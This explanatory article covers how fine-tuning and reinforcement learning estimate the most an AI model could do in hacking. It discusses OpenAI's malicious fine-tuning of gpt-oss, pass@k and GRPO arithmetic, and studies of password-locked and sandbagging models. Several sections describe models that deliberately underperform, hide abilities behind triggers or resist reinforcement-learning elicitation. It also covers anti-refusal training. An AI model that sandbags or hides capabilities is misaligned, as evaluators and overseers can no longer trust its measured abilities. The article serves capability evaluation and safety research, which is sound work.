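# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a way to estimate the most an AI model could do in hacking

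## What it means to train a model to find its hacking ability

Large language models can write programs, run commands on a computer and search code for flaws, all of which are useful for breaking into systems. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute therefore test how well a model can hack, usually without training it further. Evaluators place the model in a harness (also called a scaffold), a program that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. They then prompt it to attempt security exercises in a sealed environment and count how many it solves.

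That count holds for one model in one setup. An attacker can write another prompt, build another harness or try a hundred times. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, can also change the model itself. Anyone can download, run and further train an open-weight model, so that attacker could be anybody. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a main flaw in how developers had judged earlier open-weight releases was that they tested the version they released, which a determined attacker need not use. The paper studies gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment therefore has to cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning,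 which is further training on chosen material.

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best possible performance on a task. The elicitation gain is the score after an elicitation method minus the score before it, on the same tasks with the same harness. A worst-case estimate describes what a model could do after a specified kind of actor has done their best to improve it. The kind of actor matters because an intelligence service would get further with the same model than a teenager with a gaming computer. Whether evaluators should train models to hack for these estimates depends largely on how much training improves performance beyond what cheaper methods achieve.

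### What an attacker can change

The first step is to rewrite the prompt, because this takes little effort and can substantially affect results, at least for weak models. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, twelve exercises in which it had to turn an ordinary account on a Linux machine into full administrator control. The model succeeded in 42.1% of runs with a detailed prompt and 21.7% with a minimal one, on the same exercises in the same harness.

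A better harness takes some engineering. It determines which tools the model has, how the model keeps track of a long session, and how long it may work. Evaluators usually measure that length in tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran leading models with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, so a failure under a tight budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. *CT0* (2026) states that a score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, measures the budget as much as the model when it is reported without the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench success rises with money and tokens, but very unevenly from model to model, and in the tests behind *Improving Methodologies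 for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget.

An attacker who fails can also try again, and in hacking they rarely need an expert to tell them whether an attempt worked, because they can see, for example, whether a password opens the account. But each retry uses about as much computing power as the first try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways an attacker can improve an agent, and separates the computing power spent during an attack from what is spent beforehand. The attacker has to spend computing power on retries at every new target, but can train the model once, in advance, and use it on many targets.

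The two remaining methods train the model, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check confirms success. RLVR is usually more expensive because the model must make many attempts during training, each on a fresh practice machine. The cost depends on the model and how ambitious the training is. Normann and colleagues put the cost of both kinds of training at about $121 for their small model and single type of task, while OpenAI, in its worst-case training of gpt-oss before release, assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The order of cost from prompting to RLVR is therefore only rough, since thousands of long attempts with a large model can easily cost more than training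 a small one.

### Refusals and skill

Further training can raise a model's hacking score because the model stops refusing or because it gets better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues distinguish "anti-refusal training" from "domain-specific capability training". Developers teach their models to turn down harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a failed task even if the model could have solved it. Anti-refusal training reveals ability the model already had, while domain-specific capability training aims to increase that ability by training the model on security tasks.

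The gpt-oss results show how much the effect of removing refusals depends on the test. On one biology test with free-form answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to comply, so removing refusals was bound to change the score. On the cybersecurity tests it never refused, so any gain had to come from something else. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model used for comparison, refused 0.7% of the time on the same kind of task. Refusals were probably rare because hacking exercises look like coursework. A model might well be more likely to refuse a request to attack a named hospital, so the absence of refusals on these exercises is weak evidence of how it would respond to an actual criminal.

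To measure how much skill training adds, an evaluator should score three versions of the model: the released one, a helpful-only one (which does not refuse harmful requests), and one trained on security tasks. The difference between the helpful-only and security-trained scores is the gain in skill. Comparing only the released and trained versions mixes that gain with the effect of fewer refusals. On a test where the released model often refuses, training that added no skill could then appear to have made the model much more dangerous.

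Wallace and colleagues note that a model could pick up dangerous ability as a by-product of fine-tuning for ordinary security work, even if no one intends harm. Finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it.

### Learning from recorded solutions

SFT starts from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: reasoning, commands and outputs. The recordings can come from a stronger model, or from the model's own earlier successes. The trainer typically throws out the failures and then adjusts the weights so that, at each point in a record, the model assigns a higher probability to what the solver wrote next. In symbols, training lowers the loss

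L = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | everything before tokenₜ)

where the sum runs over the tokens that the solver wrote.

The main attraction is that the model can learn from someone else's solutions to tasks it can't yet solve. But a recording covers only the situations its solver encountered. If the model mistypes a path that the solver always typed correctly, it has to recover without having seen a recovery. Normann and colleagues give this as a reason for following SFT with a stage in which the model learns from its own attempts.

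*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the most common form of the reinforcement learning stage, writes SFT and reinforcement learning as versions of one formula. Each training step changes the probability of some tokens, and a weight scales the change. In SFT the weight is 1 for every token in the record, which pushes all their probabilities up. In reinforcement learning the weight depends on how the attempt turned out, and it can be negative, which pushes the probability down.

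### Learning from trial and reward

RLVR needs tasks that a program can grade. Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) suit it well because a player solves these security puzzles by recovering a hidden string, the flag, which a program can check against the correct one. Normann and colleagues placed a random secret in a file that only the machine's administrator could read, and an agent won if it produced the secret.

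The method from *DeepSeekMath* goes by the name of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight, each time from the same starting point. Because chance plays a part in the choice of each token, the attempts differ. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The trainer then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

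Finally, the trainer adjusts the weights to make tokens from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older method, typically needed a second model of about the same size to predict how well an attempt would go. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

Suppose 2 of the 8 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training makes a clever command in a failed attempt less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. The clever command can become more likely on balance only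 over many attempts.

If none of the eight attempts succeeds, every reward equals the average of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group of G attempts with k successes scales with √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. This is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. Normann and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the example above to 0.75 and −0.25, but eight equal rewards would still give eight advantages of zero.

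This is a serious problem for hacking, because the tasks that matter most for a risk assessment are the ones the model can barely do. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure: 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate.

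| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no success | Expected attempts to see both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 |
| 5% | 66% | 20 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3 |

Making a hundred attempts at a school mathematics problem takes little compute, but hacking attempts can take far more. The UK AI Security Institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the set of 71 CTFs that McFadyen and colleagues analyse, so a hundred attempts could use five billion. Failed attempts also tend to be the longer ones. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed.

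As a partial remedy, *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. This keeps groups with no training signal from diluting the training step, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. Filtering also can't produce a success on a task the model always fails. Partial credit for progress would help if it could be checked reliably, but Normann and colleagues had no reliable check that worked across their different types of task. Instead, they ran SFT first until the model solved a fair share of the training tasks by itself, reasoning that RLVR needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

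### Counting attempts

Evaluators express the benefit of retries as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. They estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If the model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25, and pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. So the same model on the same task looks mediocre or strong depending on k. For a whole benchmark, evaluators average the result over the tasks.

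How much retries raise that average depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, five attempts leave it at 50%. If the other solves every task half the time, five attempts bring it to 97%. Retries also matter for training, because the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is pass@8, which is about 8% at a 1% success rate. Anything that raises pass@8, including a better prompt, gives RLVR more groups with a success to learn from.

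Published scores use different values of k. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, k was 12 in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither score can be compared directly with a single-attempt score. A high k also makes sense only if failed attempts are harmless. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own machine can retry as often as they like, but someone entering wrong passwords on a live login page gets locked out, so pass@1 is the relevant measure there.

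### The tests that recur

Research in this field often uses the same few benchmarks. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from PicoCTF, a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten as unsolvable because of dead servers, a missing file and flags hidden in images, so even a perfect text-only agent could not score 100% on the full set. NYU CTF has 200 challenges from New York University's annual security competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions.

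CyberGym uses real software instead of puzzles. It covers about 1,500 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, and the agent has to produce a "proof of concept", an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the full process of finding, proving and repairing a flaw, with 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The Last Ones, one of two ranges that the UK AI Security Institute uses, has 32 steps. Ranges resemble a real intrusion more closely than CTFs do, although Wallace and colleagues caution that the five they used do not fully match a real company's network. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

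Since a program can grade all of these tasks, evaluators can use the same sort of task to train a model and to test it. This is convenient, but a model that has trained on a puzzle may remember the answer. An elicitation gain is therefore convincing only on held-out tasks, which are tasks left out of the training data.

### Percentage points and relative gains

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's pass@1 on NYU CTF from 2.0% to 7.7%. This is a gain of 5.7 percentage points and nearly a fourfold improvement, though the model still fails more than nine times in ten. Normann and colleagues used SFT to raise their model from 40.8% to 79.2%, which is a gain of 38.4 points but not quite a doubling. *Cyber-Zero* had about twice the effect when measured by ratio, while Normann and colleagues had almost seven times the effect when measured in points. Reporting a ratio for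 one and points for the other can therefore make either effect look larger.

For a risk assessment, percentage points are usually a better unit than ratios because they measure how many more tasks out of a hundred an attacker could now complete. Even a small gain produces a large ratio when the starting score is near zero, and the ratio is undefined if that score is exactly zero. But points can understate an improvement when the starting score is high. RLVR raised the score of Normann and colleagues' model by only 14.1 points, from 79.2% to 93.3%, but failures fell from 25 in 120 runs to 8.

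In their headline result, Wei and colleagues report an improvement of "more than 40%" on InterCode CTF. This is relative to a starting rate of 0.58, so the gain is more than 23 percentage points. A gain of 40 points would mean that the model solved nearly everything. The starting rate is also a pass@1, which counts only one attempt per task, while their largest gains come from methods that allow many attempts, so some of the improvement comes from trying repeatedly.

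## What training can and cannot prove about a model's ceiling

When a prompted model fails a hacking task, it may lack the ability, or the prompt and harness may have failed to bring it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

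Better elicitation can greatly increase a model's measured performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them when the benchmark first appeared. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. This example involves no training, so it shows only that evaluators can miss much of what a model can do. The case for training also requires a reason to think that training reveals abilities that prompting does not.

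Prompting depends on somebody thinking of the right words, whereas training adjusts the weights automatically towards whatever scores well. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies this to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In an "inability" argument, a developer tries to show that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. The argument fails if testers elicited too little of the model's capability. Where the threat includes sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues therefore expect testers to fine-tune the model as well as give it tools and better prompts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) similarly argues that a developer has a stronger safety case if a dangerous capability doesn't surface even after reinforcement learning (RL).

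A failed training run is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when training would probably have worked if the ability were there. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability, and that prompting would miss it half the time. After prompting fails, the chance drops to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If training would miss only 10% of the cases that prompting missed, a failed training run lowers the chance to about 2%. If training would miss 80% of them, perhaps because the evaluator has poor data, a failed run lowers the chance only to about 15%, despite the expense of training.

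Hacking tasks suit training because a program can check whether the model succeeded. This is true beyond CTFs, since Goemans and colleagues note that testers can usually recast even a long cyber-range exercise as a search for a flag. Training is harder in other fields. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody may be able to write ideal demonstrations for open-ended work such as research, and that RL can replace demonstrations only if someone can reliably judge the results. However, an automatic check rewards only what it checks. A model that sets off every alarm on its way to the flag still gets full marks, so training finds the model's ceiling on the exercise, which may be quite different from its ceiling against a defended company.

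### Why a trained score is still a lower bound

Write S(m) for the score that a model reaches with elicitation method m, which includes the prompt, the harness, the retries and any training. The model's ceiling is the highest S(m) over all possible methods. An evaluator tries a handful of methods and keeps the best, so

best score found ≤ ceiling

A training run can raise the best score found, but it can't show how far that score is from the model's ceiling. Someone with better data or a larger budget may later train the same model to a higher score. A score reached through training is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as is a score reached through prompting, though the trained one is usually higher.

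A trained model's score can also overstate what the model can do if the evaluator measures it carelessly. On a test of 40 tasks, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. An evaluator who saves ten versions of the model during training, tests them all on those 40 tasks and reports the best score will probably report one that is too high. Choosing the version on one set of tasks and scoring it on another avoids this.

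Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds as long as evaluators infer capabilities from observed behaviour. They know of no principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out a model's best performance. More fine-tuning, a new harness or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success. They also worry about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of an attack looks safe, but it might learn the missing skills during a real operation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting on AI safety, likewise states that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

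This is logically hard to dispute, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody can show that no burglar will ever open a given safe, but manufacturers can rate safes by how long they resist someone with a stated set of tools. Evaluators can try to make a similarly limited claim about a model.

### A bound for a stated attacker

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. For misuse, they write, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit, and the model's full potential doesn't matter. (It would matter for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.) So the evaluator doesn't have to reach the ceiling, only to do at least as well as the attacker:

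attacker's best score ≤ evaluator's best score ≤ ceiling

Evaluators have to argue for the assumption that they can get more out of a model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but doubt they can outdo nation-states, which have money and specialists and whose true abilities are classified. In 2024 they also thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time were missing dangerous capabilities or important routes of attack.

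If a company keeps a model's weights private, its evaluators have a large advantage because they can train the model, while most attackers can only prompt it. That advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights. Once the weights are public, attackers and evaluators have much the same access, so evaluators have to outdo attackers in effort, skill and data.

Data is the hardest of these to match. An evaluator can spend more on computing than a criminal group would, but cannot buy a data set that its owner keeps secret. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with its own unpublished database of vulnerabilities. Better demonstrations can produce a better model, so the evaluator's fine-tuning is weaker evidence of what that state could achieve. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better result in the real world would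 still fall short of serious harm. This is sensible, but someone has to guess how much difference the secret data would make.

A usable bound therefore has to specify who the attacker is, whether they have the weights, how much they can spend, what data they have and what period the estimate covers. "A criminal group with the weights, a million dollars of computing and public data would solve at most 40% of these tasks within a year" may turn out false, but other people can examine its assumptions and try to beat the number. "This model can't hack" gives them no assumptions to examine and no number to beat. The time limit is especially important for open-weight models, because training methods improve and the developer can't withdraw the model after release. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may therefore need more foresight.

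In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score a model would likely reach if it were enhanced about as much as a motivated bad actor would enhance it, including through fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing during use. They also want testers to use versions of the model whose safeguards don't suppress its abilities. But they concede that there will always be some way to improve a score, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. They think doing more than an attacker would is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, but they leave the right amount as an open question.

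This conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart's requirement that evaluators outdo attackers. An evaluator who only matches the attacker's effort estimates what a typical attacker of that kind would achieve, and some will do better through luck or a good idea. Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger argument if the evaluator wants to call the result a bound, but matching may be enough if the result is one input to a decision that also leaves a safety margin.

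Teams still need a rule for when to stop. Goemans and colleagues suggest revising the prompts, harness and fine-tuning on a separate development set until testers see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. But returns also diminish when a team has run out of ideas. Outsiders could at least judge the effort if teams stated the resources they used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to scale elicitation to the actors in its threat models, but criticises the developer for not specifying details such as the computing used for fine-tuning.

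### Revealing an ability and creating one

One objection is that training may change the ability it is supposed to measure. A model trained on thousands of attacks may have learned to hack from that training, in which case its score reflects the training at least as much as the original model's ability.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to separate training that elicits a capability from training that creates one. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviours within reach is creation. This use of "elicitation" is narrower than that of evaluators, who count any effort to raise the score. Whether training counts as elicitation or creation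 depends on the model, the sampling method, the test and the computing budget, and can't be settled by whether the training is SFT or RL. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add behaviour that the weaker model would never have produced, while RL often just makes a rare success common.

A formula shows how RL does this. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, with a strength β. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y and R(y) is its reward, the ideal result of training gives y a probability proportional to

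p(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β)

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. The table applies it to several starting points.

| Success rate before training | Ideal success rate after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% |

A model that solved a task once in ten thousand attempts now solves it more often than not, which would look like a new skill on an ordinary test. Li and Liu would still count this as elicitation, provided that the rare success was within reach of a realistic sampling budget. The table also shows a best case for RL, because it assumes that training finds the ideal result, whereas a real run has to find some successes by chance before it can reinforce them.

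Attacks with many steps make it even harder to tell whether training revealed an ability or added one. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and the model manages each one 10% of the time, independently. It completes the whole intrusion once in ten billion attempts, or in practice never. If training on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the model completes the intrusion about 35% of the time. Before training, it could already do each step some of the time, but it had no realistic chance of doing all ten in a row. Li and Liu place such behaviours behind "barriers", near the edge of the accessible support.

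*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions that separate teaching a model a skill from eliciting one it already has, and calls understanding the difference essential for capability evaluation and safety. The difference matters much less for a worst-case estimate of an open-weight model, because an attacker who ends up with a capable hacking model has no reason to care whether the skill was there before training. If the attacker could obtain the weights, data and compute, the skill is part of what the release made possible.

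Whether training revealed a skill or created it matters in some cases. If attackers can use a model only through its developer's service and can't fine-tune it, they don't have access to a skill that training created, and the trained score overstates the risk unless someone steals the weights. The distinction also matters when the skill comes almost entirely from the training. If the same data and budget would make any freely available model equally good at hacking, releasing one more model adds little danger. Evaluators can check this by giving an existing model the same training and comparing the results.

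### Models with a hidden ability

To learn how often training misses an ability, researchers need a model that certainly has the ability but doesn't show it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it didn't. They then trained these "password-locked" models further without the password and compared their scores with those the password would have unlocked. Most experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining flaws in code, but not hacking.

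On tasks with long answers, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, usually even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. Demonstrations from a subject that they had never locked were much less useful.

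The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, however many solutions they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, was weaker evidence about Claude 3's limits than it appeared. Training also only partly recovered the ability to explain faulty code. Even with the reference explanations, the models scored well below what they achieved with the password.

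RL, which rewarded correct answers without giving demonstrations, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer for RL to reinforce. When the locked model produced random text, RL failed. In conditions like the last two cases, a failed training run is weak evidence about what the model can do, as with the 80% miss rate in the example above.

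Parts of the study's design probably make training look better at recovering hidden abilities than it is. The researchers trained the strong behaviour into the models before hiding it, so it may have been easier to find than an ability that arose by itself. They also hid it with fairly light fine-tuning. In a toy experiment with very small models, recovery still happened when the ability was hidden from the start of training, but it took two to four times as much data. And because the password reveals only what a model can already do, the study can't show how much new skill a longer training run could add.

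### The auditing games

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic published a harder test involving sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability behind a password-like trigger. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had made them. One, code-named Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on CTF-style hacking exercises.

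Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. They were confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release. In the next phase, they could train the models, and did so on a single recorded solution to a task from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, above the level it reached with its password, and the team classified it correctly. They still got only two of the five right, which is worse than guessing.

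The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking during the game. When the researchers did so afterward, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on InterCode CTF by about 35 percentage points. The password that undoes the red team's lock raised it by only 13, so most of the gain can't have come from undoing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about using the tools, or brought out ability that the original model didn't show either. The blue team's method also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which tends to inflate gains. An evaluator who took all 35 points as hidden ability would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was sandbagging, even if the final score was a fair guide to what an attacker could get from it.

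Training on tasks other than hacking doesn't always reveal a model's hacking ability. A single demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but demonstrations of reasoning and programming tasks didn't improve Oak's. In the first phase, a change of prompt had raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, and the blue team had put the chance that it was sandbagging on hacking at 75%. After the training, the team lowered its estimate to 45% and wrongly cleared the model. An evaluator who wants to rule out hidden hacking ability should train on hacking tasks rather than rely on whether the model improves at general programming.

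The team also trained models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models' test scores didn't improve and mostly fell, so a helpful-only model can still hide what it can do.

Some honest models improved with training too. One gained 10 points on a difficult science test from a single demonstration. Several reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, but only because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. A gain from training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only wants to know how capable the model is, provided the test tasks are kept out of the training data. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the task in question to remove any sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it.

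Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. That seems right for a model that hides its skill from everyone, since it would be no more useful to a criminal than to an evaluator until someone trained it, but not for a model that can tell a test from a real target. The games are weak evidence of how common such behaviour would be or how hard it would be to remove. They involved one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. Both sandbagging models in the main game were made from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to undo than a password lock.

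Both studies had good demonstrations to train on, but these may not exist for the most capable models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an AI system might find kinds of vulnerability that no human has identified, and nobody can record solutions for those in advance. RLVR avoids this problem in principle, because it needs only a way to check the result. But in 2026 Jang and colleagues produced models that resisted RL elicitation on biosecurity and AI research tasks. If RL brings no improvement, an evaluator should therefore also try SFT wherever solutions are available for training.

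## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss before release

Before releasing gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and then measured the result. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They applied it to biology and cybersecurity, two of the three fields that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. They skipped the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that.

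The framework has a level called "High" for capabilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI wanted to know whether somebody could train gpt-oss to that level once the weights were public. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High in either field. In cybersecurity, the training barely changed the score. Either gpt-oss was already close to the most it could do, or the training and tests were not good enough to reveal further ability.

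### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for RL, the ability to collect training data on hacking, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on someone else's. The researchers trained gpt-oss as this attacker would, with the RL software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so they probably had better tools than most such attackers.

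The assumption that the attacker can't build a model from scratch needs some care. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, which is only a guess at the rental price, the run cost $4.2 million, itself a seven-figure sum. The main obstacles for this attacker must therefore be a lack of expertise and data, and the cost of failed experiments. The assumption is still reasonable, because anyone who could build an equally good model would gain little from the release of this one.

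This description covers most of what a usable bound needs, but it sets no time limit. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how much computing their run used, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI used the attacker's whole budget or a small part of it.

### What the model trained on

The training tasks were CTFs from public competitions such as CSAW, SEKAI CTF and Google CTF. OpenAI's in-house security expert had sorted challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional sets by the skill they demand, and a fourth set was uncategorised. The model trained on 264 challenges from the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, which covered cryptography, web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and several other areas. The researchers used Cybench, minus a few challenges that overlapped with their other sets, to decide when to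 stop training. They kept the professional challenges for the final test.

Holding the professional challenges out of training is good practice, but it puts the evaluator at a disadvantage. They are the hardest of the CTFs and probably the most useful to learn from. An attacker has no reason to hold them back, but OpenAI needed them for a clean test, so its model learned from easier material than an attacker's model could have.

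During training, the model worked in a terminal with common security tools installed, and it could browse the web. Browsing made cheating easy, because players publish their solutions to old challenges. The researchers had o3 search for every site that carried solutions or source code, and blocked them all. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag, or its name unless the name was an ordinary security term. They saw no cheating. The challenges are public, though, so gpt-oss may have already seen solutions to some of them in its original training, which would raise its score both before and after MFT.

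The training had two parts. One produced a helpful-only version that kept the model's general ability, and the other used the CTFs to build hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues report results for the helpful-only version separately.

### What the training achieved

On the professional CTFs, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional set. The o3 used for comparison was the released model, which had not been through MFT.

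The cyber ranges were harder, and no model solved any of the five unaided. Four were easy, with goals such as gaining administrator rights in a small network. The fifth, of medium difficulty, simulated an online retailer and required the agent to break into several machines in turn. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five.

OpenAI ran 30 trials on each of the five ranges. Thirty failures in a row on one range are not conclusive, because a model that succeeds 9.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 30. Given twelve independent attempts, that same model would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The five ranges together give stronger evidence. If a model fails all 150 trials, its average success rate is unlikely to be above 2%.

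The range results couldn't show whether training had helped. The original model, the trained model and o3 all scored zero, but the trained model might still have got further into the network before it failed. Scoring the number of steps completed might have revealed a difference. The results did answer OpenAI's main question, which was whether the model could carry out a complete attack on a small network by itself.

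It is unclear whether any model solved a range when given hints, in the form of a rough plan of attack. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with them. According to the model card, no model solved any range, with or without hints. The difference may be because the paper reports on a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card on the one OpenAI released.

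In biology, malicious fine-tuning raised several scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. But the trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, by one point.

### How large a gain the test could have missed

A result "within the confidence intervals" means little unless readers know how wide the intervals are, which depends largely on the number of challenges. Neither the paper nor the model card gives the number of professional challenges. The card gives only a rough total for the test set, more than 100 challenges across all levels.

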